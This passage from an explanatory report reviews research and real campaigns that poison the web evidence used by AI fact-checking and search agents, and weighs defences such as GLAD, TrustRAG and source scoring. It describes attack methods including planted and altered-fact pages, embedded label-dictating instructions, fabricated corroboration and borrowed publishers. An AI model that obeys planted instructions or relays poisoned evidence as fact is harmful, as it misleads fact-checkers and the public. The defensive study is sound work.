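He and colleagues put their documents directly into each claim's collection. A real attacker has to publish them, wait for a search engine to index them, and hope they rank near the top for queries the attacker can only guess. Ou and colleagues attacked through the claim's wording partly because they consider control over the evidence "often unrealistic or inaccessible" when a system searches the open web.

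He and colleagues point out that AVeriTeC's documents come from 397,491 sources, including sites where anyone can post. This shows that publishing is easy, but not that a search engine would rank the new pages highly. Their systems chose documents only by similarity to the query, from a collection of several hundred. A search engine chooses from billions of pages and also uses signals such as a site's reputation.

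The 42.4% is therefore better understood as the chance of success once the documents are among the candidates. If an attacker had a one in four chance of getting them there, the overall chance of success would be about 11%.

Some attackers can edit a page that already ranks well instead of getting a new one to rank. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviews attacks on agents that search the web at length and write reports. In one attack, WARP, the attacker rewrites about 13 words on a single page of user-written content that agents often retrieve. Agents retrieved the page in 57% to 76% of research runs and cited it in 38% to 51% of reports. A citation shows that the planted words got through the search, but not that they changed the report's conclusion.

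Planted pages can also influence what an agent looks for next. Luo and colleagues planted pages that introduced an invented standard for comparing the options. Across 3,520 simulated research runs, these pages made the attacker's favourite the top recommendation in 16% to 28% of reports, depending on the version. The experiment tested recommendations rather than verdicts, but a similar trick might work on a fact-checker. An attacker could plant a page with an invented official rule that excludes bridges from height rankings, and an agent that adopted the rule would drop the Millau Viaduct from its search.

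None of the 34 studies that Luo and colleagues reviewed tested poisoning from start to finish on a commercial product. Two other recent experiments each test only one part of the attack. *Debate to Deceive* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) places a false passage directly in the model's evidence field, so it tests only whether the passage changes the verdict. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) measures only retrieval, and describes its conditions as "stress assumptions, not estimates of real-world attack frequency".

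The experiments may also make the second condition look easier to meet than it is. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that real systems can consider a document's publisher and date, while their tests used only text. A page about French architecture on a website registered last week should raise more suspicion than the same words without a source.

Ou and colleagues are probably right about well-covered subjects. Hundreds of established pages give the heights of the Eiffel Tower and the Millau Viaduct, and a planted page would be unlikely to outrank them. Their argument is much weaker for a rumour that appeared this morning, because few pages mention it and planted ones have little competition in the search results. Real campaigns have already planted whole websites.

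The model is also easier to mislead when it has little other information. Wu and colleagues grouped FEVER claims by how GPT-4o had judged them before the attack, both from memory and with genuine evidence. The attack succeeded on 52% of the claims GPT-4o had judged correctly both times, and on 98% of those for which it had found too little information both times. Fact-checkers often deal with claims of the second kind, because nobody has reported on them yet.

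### True documents that mislead

An attacker can mislead a fact-checking system without publishing anything false. For example, the attacker could publish a page with the question "What is the tallest structure in Paris?" and the correct answer, the Eiffel Tower. A careless system checking the false claim that the Eiffel Tower is the tallest structure in France might retrieve the page, overlook the difference and mark the claim as supported. A filter that tested each document for falsehood would let the page through.

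*Lazy Grounding* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows that search agents do make this kind of mistake. In one example, the question is which film officially won the Oscar for Best Picture in a year when the presenters first announced the wrong film. The agent finds a true statement about the film announced first and names that film as the winner.

Zhang and colleagues took 100 questions from each of four benchmarks and changed a detail in each question so that the correct answer was different. They added documents that truthfully answered the changed questions, then asked three agents the original ones. Accuracy fell by an average of 5.9 points across the 12 combinations of agent and benchmark. The largest drop was 17.3 points, from 69.3% to 52.0%, for Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch agent on the XBench benchmark. The agent gave the answer to the changed question in 27% of its runs on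 that benchmark.

Gemini 3 Flash lost only 3.3 points on XBench, although the added documents appeared in its search results just as reliably. In a sample of 100 runs per model, Tongyi opened at least one of them in 74 runs and Gemini in only 2. On another benchmark, the added documents raised Gemini's accuracy from 43.0% to 52.3%, apparently because it sometimes used them as clues. Another drawback of filtering out such pages is that a true page about a related question can help a careful reader.

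These agents were answering questions rather than checking claims, so the size of the effect on a fact-checking system is unknown. Zhang and colleagues also simulated the search by mixing their documents with real Google results, to avoid contaminating the web with answers to benchmark questions. Like Fact2Fiction, the experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether such pages would rank in search results.

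Attackers can also plant documents that are accurate but one-sided. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) observes that checking documents against outside knowledge, or against one another, depends on the planted text containing verifiable errors. Accurate pages that mention only one side of a dispute contain no such errors.

A better check is to compare each document with the exact claim. Zhang and colleagues tested a simple version by telling GPT-5 mini to keep the original question's conditions fixed and to state exactly what each piece of evidence supports before using it. On XBench, this cut the share of runs in which the model adopted the neighbouring answer from 20.7% to 14.3%, without reducing accuracy on untampered searches. But accuracy with the misleading documents present rose only from 52.0% to 53.7%, so in most of the runs where the instructions kept the model from adopting the neighbouring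 answer, it probably gave a different wrong one.

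## Filtering and weighing evidence that may be false

Comparing a passage carefully with the claim doesn't help if the passage is false. A system can try to remove false passages before the language model reads them, or it can help the model weigh them. Both are difficult because the system doesn't know in advance which passages are false. Each defence therefore looks for indirect signs, such as strange wording or an unknown publisher, and an attacker who knows which signs it uses can try to avoid them.

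### Removing text that looks odd

The simplest filters look for text that reads strangely, so they can miss fluent lies. The perplexity filter failed against Fact2Fiction for this reason, and Zhou, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *TrustRAG* that it would also miss many other planted texts.

More elaborate screening has the same weakness. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, tested Aegis, the author's own software for storing what an AI agent has learned. Its four-stage screen caught 83% of the hidden instructions in one benchmark, but it accepted all 360 plainly worded false statements, such as the wrong number of playlists in a user's Spotify account, because nothing in their wording showed that they were false. These statements made up 1.2% of the stored material, but they cut the agent's accuracy on questions about that material from 85% to 30%.

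### Removing passages that resemble one another

An attacker who asks a language model for five false passages about one claim will often get five similar texts. Two defences, TrustRAG and RAGDefender, look for this similarity.

TrustRAG starts with the kind of two-group filter that He and colleagues tried against Fact2Fiction. It also compares the passages' wording to avoid throwing out genuine passages grouped with a false one. The language model then writes what it can about the question without using the passages, compares this with the remaining passages, and answers from whichever source it rates as more reliable.

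Zhou and colleagues tested TrustRAG on factual questions for which every retrieved passage was false. They report that it cut the attack's success rate from 98% to 2% and raised accuracy from 2% to 83%. The model must have relied mainly on its memory, since it had no genuine passages and could answer 70% of these questions without any search. It could not rely on memory to check a rumour that started the same day.

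RAGDefender estimates how many passages are false by grouping them and counting shared keywords, then removes the passages that appear most often among the most similar pairs. It needs no extra calls to a language model. Kim, Lee and Koo (2025) tested it in *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* with four false passages for every genuine one. The share of responses from Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro containing the attacker's answer fell from 89% to 2%.

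However, genuine passages can also be very similar, for instance when a dozen newspapers print the same agency report. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) found TrustRAG effective against most attacks, but its filter often removed every retrieved text even when all were genuine. In many settings, accuracy dropped below that of an ordinary system under no attack, usually by more than 20%. For simple questions, RAGDefender splits the passages into two groups and always treats one as false, so it removes passages even when there is no attack.

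Attackers can also generate their passages using several methods. *ShieldRAG* (2026) points out that such passages have no consistent traits, which makes it hard for a clustering filter to remove them all.

### How GLAD scores passages

GLAD, which Qazi, McCrae and Nasir (2026) describe in *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking*, makes nearly the opposite assumption and treats a passage as suspicious if it fits poorly with the others. They reason that genuine reports about a claim share facts and subject matter. A false passage has to resemble the claim closely enough for the system to retrieve it, but it contradicts the other evidence.

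GLAD takes the 20 passages that the search ranked highest and keeps the 10 least suspicious. It begins with a peer-coherence score, which is a passage's average similarity to all the others. For passage *i* among *k* passages,

coherence(*i*) = (sum of its similarities to the other passages) / (*k* − 1)

Suppose a system is checking the claim that the Eiffel Tower is the tallest structure in France, and it retrieves four passages. Passages A and B are accurate articles about the Millau Viaduct, C is an accurate table of heights, and D is a planted article that supports the claim. The similarities in this example are invented.

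| | A | B | C | D | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.8 / 3 = 0.6 |
| B | 0.8 | – | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.8 / 3 = 0.6 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.7 | – | 0.5 | 1.8 / 3 = 0.6 |
| D | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | – | 1.2 / 3 = 0.4 |

GLAD subtracts coherence from 1 to get a suspicion score, which is 0.4 for A, B and C and 0.6 for D.

It then calculates a word-based isolation score. It sorts the passages into three groups by vocabulary, giving more weight to distinctive words and two-word phrases, and assumes that the largest group is the legitimate one. The score is

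0.6 × (distance from the centre of the largest group) + 0.4 × (1 − the share of passages in its own group)

A passage therefore looks suspicious if its vocabulary is unusual or if few others share its group.

Finally, GLAD rescales both scores so that the lowest in each set is 0 and the highest is 1, then averages them. In the example, the rescaled coherence suspicion is 0 for A, B and C and 1 for D. Suppose the rescaled word scores are 0.2 for A, 0 for B, 1 for C (a table has an unusual vocabulary) and 0.7 for D. The averages are then 0.1, 0, 0.5 and 0.85. If GLAD discards the half of the passages with the highest averages, it removes D, the planted article, but also C, an accurate source.

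None of this arithmetic measures accuracy. If A, B and C were planted pages and D was the only accurate one, GLAD would still remove D and keep two false pages, given the same similarities.

### GLAD's results

Qazi and colleagues tested GLAD on two collections of claims and web evidence, RAWFC (three labels) and LIAR-RAW (six labels). For every training claim, a language model wrote five false sentences, each using a different kind of argument, such as citing an authority or saying that no records existed.

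GLAD removed 70% to 86% of the retrieved false sentences, compared with 54% to 72% for TrustRAG and 27% to 38% for RAGDefender. But GLAD always discards half of the passages, so its results should be compared with the roughly 50% that discarding 10 passages at random would remove. If RAGDefender also discarded half in this test, as the set-up suggests, it did worse than chance.

Qazi and colleagues say RAGDefender did poorly because it was made for garbled or computer-optimised text. That can't be the whole explanation, because Kim and colleagues also tested it on fluent false passages. Two other differences probably mattered more. RAGDefender looks for passages that closely resemble one another, but this attack used five different arguments. False passages also equalled or outnumbered genuine ones in Kim and colleagues' tests, whereas here they were usually a minority.

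On its own, the word score detected only 17% to 27% of false sentences, which means it mostly removed genuine ones. Yet adding it to the coherence score raised detection from 57–78% to 70–86%. The two scores seem to produce different errors, but it's hard to know whether they would complement each other on other data.

The attack's largest reported effect was a 46.9% relative loss in F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. F1 on LIAR-RAW fell from 0.2797 to 0.1484, a drop of about 0.13 from an already low score. This result comes from a single run, with one random seed. In a related test averaged over five seeds, F1 fell from 0.266 to 0.133. GLAD brought it back up to 0.239 and TrustRAG to 0.226, but the difference between them was smaller than GLAD's own variation between runs. On RAWFC, the attack itself lowered F1 by only about 0.04.

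These losses occurred when the verifier, a small classifier called DeBERTa, learned from evidence that contained false sentences and then judged the test claims using clean evidence. The experiment is therefore a warning to anyone who trains a verifier on documents from the open web. It doesn't show what happens when a live system finds a planted page during a check, which is the attack a newsroom faces if it uses a ready-made language model.

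The attacker also knew nothing about GLAD. Qazi and colleagues suggest that an attacker who knew about it could match the vocabulary of the genuine passages, and they call testing this the most pressing next step.

### When false evidence reaches the model

Some false passages will get past any filter, so the model's ability to weigh evidence also matters. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GPE*, tested this ability with 638 claims about politics, celebrities, science, medicine, history and everyday life. The labels were true, mostly true, half true, mostly false, false and uncertain. They gave each system three documents per claim and replaced none, one, two or all three with false evidence.

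They used four kinds of false evidence:

- persuasive misleading passages in the style of FakeGPT, an earlier study of machine-written fake news
- documents in the style of PoisonedRAG, written to support a chosen wrong label
- real documents with key facts altered, such as a date, name or quantity
- documents with an embedded instruction telling the model which label to return

They also compared four ways of reaching a verdict. The direct method asks the model for a verdict. RAFTS builds arguments for and against the claim before judging it, SAFE splits the claim into separate facts, and STEEL assesses the evidence in stages. The table shows how often GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, gave exactly the correct label with each method when one of the three documents was false.

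| Method | All genuine | FakeGPT style | PoisonedRAG style | Altered facts | Embedded instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 50.2% | 46.2% | 37.9% | 38.7% | 40.9% |
| RAFTS | 51.7% | 27.3% | 14.1% | 9.2% | 22.3% |
| SAFE | 49.2% | 32.9% | 21.2% | 16.8% | 27.1% |
| STEEL | 53.9% | 44.2% | 35.9% | 32.9% | 52.5% |

Embedded instructions barely affected STEEL, whose score fell from 53.9% to 52.5%, but a single document with altered facts lowered it to 32.9%. The model DeepSeek-V4-Flash showed the same pattern, scoring 52.5% on genuine evidence, 52.5% with embedded instructions and 30.6% with altered facts.

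STEEL's resistance didn't carry over because the two attacks exploit different weaknesses. Wang and colleagues explain that STEEL's stages can detect text that reads like an instruction and keep the raw documents away from the final decision, but an altered fact doesn't look like an instruction. Suppose an attacker changes the height of the Millau Viaduct in a real article from 343 metres to 323. Even with every step working as intended, STEEL could extract the false number, pass it to the final stage and wrongly conclude that the 330-metre Eiffel Tower is taller.

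Splitting a claim into facts has the same limitation, because the system still checks each fact against the altered document. On GPT-5.4, the direct method handled altered facts better than the three more elaborate methods. That ranking may not hold in other tests, since each configuration ran only once and RAFTS did much better on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, at 31.5%.

Exact scoring also exaggerates some of the falls. A second measure gives partial credit for nearby labels, such as "mostly false" for "false". On that measure, RAFTS fell from 82.5 to 61.4 out of 100 under altered facts, so many of its wrong labels were probably close to the right ones. STEEL fell from 84.7 to 67.1.

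### Scoring sources

A system can also give more weight to sources with a good reputation. This should help against a new website full of planted articles. But it assumes that trusted publishers are usually right and that the evidence needed for the verdict comes from them.

Karunanidhi's tests on Aegis show how hard it is to choose the weight. The software ranks each stored item mainly by adding two numbers:

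score = (similarity weight × similarity to the question) + (trust weight × trust in the source)

Ordinary conversations had a trust value of 0.7, and material from untrusted channels had 0. The false statements scored about 0.32 higher than the true ones on similarity to the questions. At the default weights of 0.60 for similarity and 0.15 for trust, the false statements gained 0.60 × 0.32 = 0.192 from similarity, while the true ones gained only 0.15 × 0.7 = 0.105 from trust. The false statements therefore usually ranked higher. Accuracy was 31.7% with source scoring and 30.0% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

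Karunanidhi then set the weights to 0.45 and 0.35. The false statements' advantage shrank to 0.144, while the trust advantage grew to 0.245. Accuracy rose to 47.5%, still far below the 85% on clean data.

The higher trust weight reduced accuracy from 85.8% to 4.2% in another test, where there were no false statements but the true answers had arrived through untrusted channels. The ranking excluded every piece of evidence that contained an answer. Most of the time the agent said it didn't know, which would be enough for an attacker who only wants to prevent a verdict.

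Fact-checkers often depend on evidence of this kind. The first proof that an official statement is wrong may be a resident's video, a post by a local specialist or a document on an obscure website. A reputation score would probably have ranked Scoopertino, the satirical site behind the supposed Sean Connery letter, low, and a coherence filter might have removed its page because it contradicted a dozen others that treated the letter as real.

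Overall accuracy can hide this loss, because most claims in a test set don't depend on one unusual source. GLAD changed F1 by at most 0.012 on clean data, which is reassuring for ordinary claims but weak evidence about the few where a single correct passage contradicts all the others.

Karunanidhi suggests limiting how much of the retrieved evidence may come from untrusted sources, instead of lowering those sources' scores. For instance, two of every ten places might go to unknown websites, so they would still appear in the list but could not fill it. The proposal is untested, and an attacker could still compete for those two places. A simpler precaution is to show the fact-checker what the filter removed.

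### Requiring independent confirmation

Journalists commonly ask for a second source before they publish. Software can imitate this by counting the pages that support a claim, but the count works only if the pages are independent. An attacker can publish a fake laboratory report, a buyer's guide and several customer reviews that all make the same false claim in different words. A system that requires three sources will count at least three, even though the attacker wrote them all.

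Majority voting fails in a similar way. Zhou and colleagues tested RobustRAG, which examines each passage separately and combines the results. On one set of questions, the PoisonedRAG attack succeeded against it 27% of the time when a fifth of the passages were false, 63% when three-fifths were, and 83% when all were.

A better test is to check where each page got its information. Ten news stories based on one press release amount to one source, even if all ten publishers are honest. GPE includes a map linking its claims and evidence to 4,120 publishers, which researchers could use to spot evidence that comes from the same publisher. But two publishers can rely on the same original document, so software would also have to trace quotations, figures and links back to where they first appeared.

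Checking a claim against a second source works best when an attacker can't easily control both. In *Oracle Poisoning*, Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues (2026) planted a record of a nonexistent security check in a database that AI agents use to answer questions about software. Three models accepted the record every time when the database was their only source. When they could also search the code, which contained no such check, two never accepted the record outright, and the third did so in 25% of runs.

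Each model had only ten runs, and two of the third model's runs failed, so the percentages are rough. The result still makes sense, because changing the code would have required getting past a separate system of reviews and permissions. For a claim about the Millau Viaduct, a call to the bridge's operator provides similar separation from the web, which checking another web page may not.

Telling a model to be sceptical does little to help it distinguish false data from clean data. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues asked three models to recheck their answers for unreliable data, without saying what might be wrong. Each model raised concerns about clean data exactly as often as about false data, in 73% to 100% of cases. A lack of confirming evidence also did little to make models suspicious. In one experiment, work records contained no sign of the security check, but the agent dismissed this by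 saying that not every change gets recorded.

### Searching further

An agent that has accepted a false page can keep searching and may correct itself. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens, using a test called HAE-GEO. The researchers invented 154 brands of products such as sunscreen and power banks, and added 770 false pages about them to a collection of 72,039 real ones. Ten agents answered 120 shopping questions. Half asked for recommendations or comparisons, and half asked the agent to verify something.

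The false pages came in three versions. The first only praised the brand, the second placed the praise in a natural-looking guide or review, and the third added apparent corroboration, such as ratings, certificates and test reports, spread over different kinds of page. The fooled rate is the share of runs in which the agent recommended an invented brand, counting only runs in which it had seen the brand on a false page. The table shows four of the ten agents, first with ordinary instructions and then with instructions to distrust unfamiliar brands and check claims independently.

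| Model | Simple praise | Natural-looking guide | Apparent corroboration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29.7% → 17.2% | 38.6% → 19.6% | 51.6% → 33.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% → 33.3% | 47.6% → 49.2% | 46.8% → 42.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 37.5% → 10.9% | 32.3% → 24.2% | 35.9% → 18.8% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 59.4% → 54.7% | 63.8% → 51.7% | 65.1% → 46.8% |

With ordinary instructions, the average for all ten agents rose from about 43% for simple praise to 51% for apparent corroboration. Their average score for recognising why the evidence was unreliable fell from 1.02 to 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 2.

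Bi and colleagues compared searching in several steps with a single search for Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-27B. The single search gave the model the top pages and required an immediate answer. Both models recommended fewer invented brands when they could search again and choose which pages to open. This held even for questions where they had seen false pages under both methods, so luck in avoiding those pages doesn't fully explain the improvement. But the models were only slightly better at recognising bad evidence, if at all.

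Letting these two models reason at length before answering also cut their fooled rates, by 9 to 20 percentage points.

The cautious instructions raised the share of runs in which agents made an independent check from about 2% to 17%. Bi and colleagues counted a check only if the agent searched for independent information about the brand and then opened a new page that wasn't part of the attack. The fooled rate still climbed from 28.6% for simple praise to 38.6% for apparent corroboration, but agents checked equally often for all three versions of the false pages, so less checking doesn't explain the extra failures.

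In Bi and colleagues' tests with the cautious instructions, an agent visibly accepted an invented brand and then properly checked it in 23 runs. It dropped the brand in 17 of them: 9 of 11 for simple praise, 6 of 9 for natural-looking guides and 2 of 3 for apparent corroboration. These results are more hopeful than the researchers' own conclusion that checking rarely leads to recovery. The numbers are too small to compare the three versions, but they suggest that the bigger problem is how seldom agents check something they have already accepted.

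The test is harder than many fact-checks in one respect, because the brand doesn't exist and the agent can't find genuine pages about it that contradict the false claims, as it could for a false claim about the Eiffel Tower. The agent has to treat the lack of independent evidence as a warning, as it would with a new rumour. Shopping advice also differs from a verdict, because an agent can weakly recommend a brand without declaring any particular claim true.

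With the extra caution, agents on average used 24.5% more tokens (the units of text that determine running costs) and made about two more searches or page visits per question. Their answers also became less useful, by 0.01 to 0.27 points on a scale from 0 to 2. A newsroom could limit these drawbacks by requiring an independent check only for the evidence that decides the verdict. The software would have to enforce that check, since most agents skipped it even when instructed to do it.

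## Real campaigns that plant sources and overload fact-checkers

Most experiments on evidence poisoning put the false documents where the system is sure to search. For a real campaign to work, someone has to publish the material, an AI system has to retrieve it, and the system's answer has to change because of it. Reports on these campaigns usually have good evidence of what was published, but much less evidence of whether AI systems retrieved it or changed their answers because of it.

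Only a few cases offer evidence that planted sources changed a chatbot's answers. One involved Apollo-9, a fitness tracker that didn't exist. In March 2026, the makers of a televised consumer investigation filled the web with fake expert reviews, rankings and customer testimonials for it. Bi and colleagues, citing the *South China Morning Post*, say that several chatbots then listed it among their top choices for a health bracelet. No genuine page could have recommended Apollo-9, so the planted ones almost certainly changed the answers. It would have been harder to get chatbots to repeat a lie about a well-documented subject.

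People can change what chatbots say about an obscure subject without deceiving anyone. Dustin Lloyd, a candidate for Missouri's state legislature, found that chatbots gave only basic facts about him and missed his focus on small businesses. According to The Straits Times' *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (2026), he published questions and answers about himself on his campaign website, and the chatbots later connected his personal history to his policies. A single web page may be enough to change their answers when little else has been written about the subject.

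### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that spread pro-Kremlin claims. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the sites do no original reporting and republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, warned that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than human readers. This tactic, which researchers call LLM grooming, involves flooding the web with false claims so that language models learn them in training or find them in searches.

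Three audits have tested how chatbots handle Russian claims of this kind. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, published the first in March 2025. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues responded with their own test in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025). The Global Disinformation Index (GDI) tested newer models in *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). The results range from 5% to about 70%, largely because the audits asked different questions and counted different things.

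| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues | GDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Published March 2025 | Tested April 2025 | Published October 2026 |
| Systems | Ten chatbots, including ChatGPT-4o, Copilot and Gemini | ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 | Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large |
| Questions | Based on 15 false stories that the network had spread | 13 questions: 5 from NewsGuard, 3 on widely debunked claims, 5 on obscure claims from Pravda sites | Topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media barely cover |
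| Result | 33% of answers repeated the false claim | 5% of 416 answers supported the false claim | About 70% of each model's 128 answers repeated the claim |

The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the false stories NewsGuard used dated from April 2022 to February 2025. Alyukov and colleagues object that NewsGuard didn't publish its full list of questions or its rules for classifying answers. They also say it used obscure questions designed to get past the chatbots' safety filters, and grouped answers that repeated a falsehood with answers that flagged it as disinformation. If so, the 33% figure overstates how often the chatbots misled anyone.

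In their own audit, 34 of the 416 chatbot answers cited a Pravda site, but only four of those used the link to support the false claim. Copilot produced almost all of these citations, but Gemini gave about two-thirds of the 21 answers that supported a falsehood.

All 34 citations came from the ten narrower questions. The three questions about widely debunked claims produced 96 answers, none of which cited a Pravda site. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the main cause is data voids, topics on which reliable sources have published little. A chatbot asked about an alleged biological laboratory in Armenia cites a Pravda site because it finds almost nothing else.

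This is a good reason not to exaggerate the danger to ordinary users, who rarely ask such questions. But fact-checkers ask them all the time because they work on new rumours. An attacker who invents an event also creates the data void, because there is no honest reporting of something that never happened. Alyukov and colleagues accept that people can create some data voids artificially. The results from the narrow questions are therefore more relevant to a fact-checking tool than the overall 5%.

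GDI asked only about data voids. Its questions were harder and covered Kremlin-aligned sites in general, so its 70% figure doesn't show that the Pravda network has become more effective since 2025. The figure also includes answers that repeated a claim in order to question it. Among answers that repeated the claim, Claude flagged or contradicted it in 60% and Mistral in 20%. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of those answers and Mistral in 48%, or about 20% and 34% of all their answers.

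One question was whether Russia had taken control of Volnoye, a village in Ukraine. GDI says it had not. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's Ministry of Defence and added that it had found only Russian state media reports and no independent confirmation. GDI counts this as repeating the claim, but a fact-checker would find the answer useful. Mistral answered yes in one test. When GDI asked it the same question eight times, its answers ranged from finding no evidence to stating the capture as settled fact, so a newsroom can't learn much about a tool by asking it a question like this only once.

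GDI also tested whether blocking known sites would help. When it excluded a list of 191 sites, the number of Claude's answers with those sites in their search results fell from 30 of 34 to 1. But the exclusion made no clear difference to how many answers agreed with the claim (10 in one condition and 13 in the other). The sample is small, but a likely explanation is that other websites carried the same claims, which blocking only the listed sites can't prevent.

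GDI also found that Claude sometimes searched the web without citing the pages it retrieved, so the researchers had to examine the text of its answers. An audit that counts only citations will miss some of those pages.

### Election websites written for chatbots

In October 2026, the Israeli security firm VisionHeight described a network of imitation local news sites aimed at the American midterm elections. Johnson (2026) reports in the CyberScoop article *The next election influence campaign will target your AI chatbot* that the network spanned at least 14 states and 460 pages. Each state typically had five or six sites, with names such as "Wolverine State Report" and "Peach State Bulletin". Some posed as news outlets and others as opinion sites, and they cited one another.

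The pages barely resemble journalism. They repeat sentences such as "Candidate X is the stronger choice" hundreds of times, with slightly different wording for housing, taxes and other issues. Few voters would read them, but someone might well ask a chatbot which candidate is better on housing. A page that closely matches that question and supplies an answer has both features that made the planted texts in PoisonedRAG work.

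The sites also specifically allowed major American AI companies to collect their pages with programs called crawlers. Many real news organisations block these crawlers, so a chatbot could have access only to the imitation of a local paper.

VisionHeight confirmed only one case of retrieval, in which Perplexity cited a site called Tarheel State Report as the first source for an answer. Johnson's article doesn't compare that answer with one given without the site, so it's unclear whether the site changed the answer. VisionHeight did not attribute the network to anyone. As of 15 October, the findings came entirely from VisionHeight, which sells threat intelligence and benefits when such threats get attention.

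The evidence that chatbots retrieved another election website, the Ballot Brief, is much stronger. One man, Ben Torres Ezrick, controls the site and built it with AI. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) quotes tests by *The Washington Post* in which ChatGPT cited the site in 22% of answers about the election and Copilot in 75%. Claude at first preferred established voter guides from non-profit organisations, but it often linked to the Ballot Brief in a second round of tests. These citation rates don't show whether the answers were wrong or slanted, but they weaken the assumption that new pages seldom reach the top of a real search, at least for local races that few other sites cover.

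In a third election case, the evidence that chatbots gave false answers is stronger than the evidence of why they did. On 20 October 2026, a video, probably made with AI, falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, of misconduct. More than 850,000 people viewed it in its first day, before X suspended the account that posted it. Graphika, a social network analysis company, linked the video to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group known for fake whistleblower videos. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, NewsGuard found that Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot were repeating the accusation the next morning.

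The accusation was new, so the chatbots had probably picked it up within a day. But the sources that AI Overview cited didn't mention it, so a reader who followed the links could not have found where it came from. It's unclear whether Storm-1516 was trying to reach chatbots, since the video had a large human audience, but a newsroom's tool could make the same mistake either way.

Campaigns like these may be more common than the few confirmed cases suggest. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, points out that a false claim in a chatbot's answer leaves no public post for anyone to flag. To find such claims, researchers have to guess what people are asking and put the same questions to the chatbot.

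### Borrowing a credible publisher

A filter that treats unknown websites as unreliable should catch many of these pages, but attackers can get around it by placing their material with a publisher that people already trust. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) summarises two such operations that OpenAI described in October 2026.

The first, which OpenAI attributed to Russian actors, ran a supposed Latin American think tank called the Social Research Center. Its public leader, Mia Clark, was an AI-made persona. OpenAI's evidence suggests that the centre's local employees didn't know they were working for a Russian group. These employees produced most of its original content, so a fact-checker who called the office might have reached a real and sincere researcher.

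The second operation, from Iran, used at least seven fake journalists to pitch articles about the war between the United States and Iran. OpenAI found almost 100 articles under their names in roughly a dozen small and medium-sized outlets. A system that scores sources by publisher would rate each article by the reputation of the outlet that printed it. Johnson's account covers publication and public reaction but includes no test of whether AI systems retrieved the articles.

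The same gap appears in the case of an Israeli-funded body that posed as an American think tank. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?*, drawing on *The Guardian*, describes it as an attempt to make chatbots argue in Israel's favour. Its website published about 100 reports and more than half a million words in nine days. Seventy-three of the reports appeared within two days, none with a named author. That pace is a useful warning sign that software could easily check for, but an operator could avoid it by publishing more slowly.

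Some campaigns copy an existing publisher instead of inventing one. NewsGuard's *Hijacking Trusted Media Brands* reports that Russian use of this tactic against the West rose by 850% in a year, although that percentage depends heavily on how low the starting figure was.

A site that imitates a fact-checker may be especially effective against an automated system. These systems often search for existing fact-checks, which Ou and colleagues found frequently helped their test model. A fake fact-check states the claim in almost the same words as the query and gives a clear verdict. War on Fakes, a pro-Russian website that appeared in early 2022, used the fact-check format to deny evidence of Russian attacks in Ukraine. None of the three audits of Russian claims measured how often AI systems mistake such pages for genuine fact-checks. A newsroom can reduce the risk by checking the exact web address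 against a list of fact-checkers it recognises, because a fake site can copy a logo or use the words "fact check".

False material can also gain credibility when other people cite it. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), produced with the Finnish company CheckFirst, found links to Pravda sites in Wikipedia articles and in Community Notes, which X users write to add context to posts. A fact-checking system that treats Wikipedia as reliable may accept a claim whose footnote leads to a Pravda site. The investigation also found that ChatGPT and Gemini used material from the network without disclosing its links to Russia. The Community Notes findings concern the sources people cited and don't show that groups coordinated their ratings to get misleading notes displayed or accurate ones hidden, which would be a more direct attack.

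Attackers can also create the citations themselves. Miller's *AI Manipulation* describes an operation that used 437 links across a group of sites to make one source look like many. It also reports that 98% of the pages in an audit let AI crawlers take their text without limit. That figure is weak evidence of intent on its own, because a website with no rules for crawlers also lets them in.

### Operation Overload

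Operation Overload, a pro-Russian campaign that CheckFirst described in 2024, sends fact-checkers large amounts of fabricated material by email and in social media posts and asks them to verify it. The items often carry the logos of real news organisations, so a fact-checker may have to contact the supposed publisher of an item before rejecting it. Alyukov and colleagues cite the campaign in a warning that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their own influence to confuse researchers and justify their budgets.

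The messages can take up time that staff would have spent on rumours people actually believe. They may also lead a newsroom to publish a debunking, which introduces the fake to readers who would never have seen it. Fact-checkers disagree about how serious the second problem is.

People who worry that fact-checks help these campaigns can point to OpenAI's 1-to-6 scale for rating influence operations. OpenAI gave the Russian think tank a 5 and the Iranian journalists a 4, partly because their stories had drawn fact-checks and official denials. Such responses are a reasonable sign that a story has spread. But if the people paying for a campaign use the same measure, fact-checking an obscure video helps its makers claim success.

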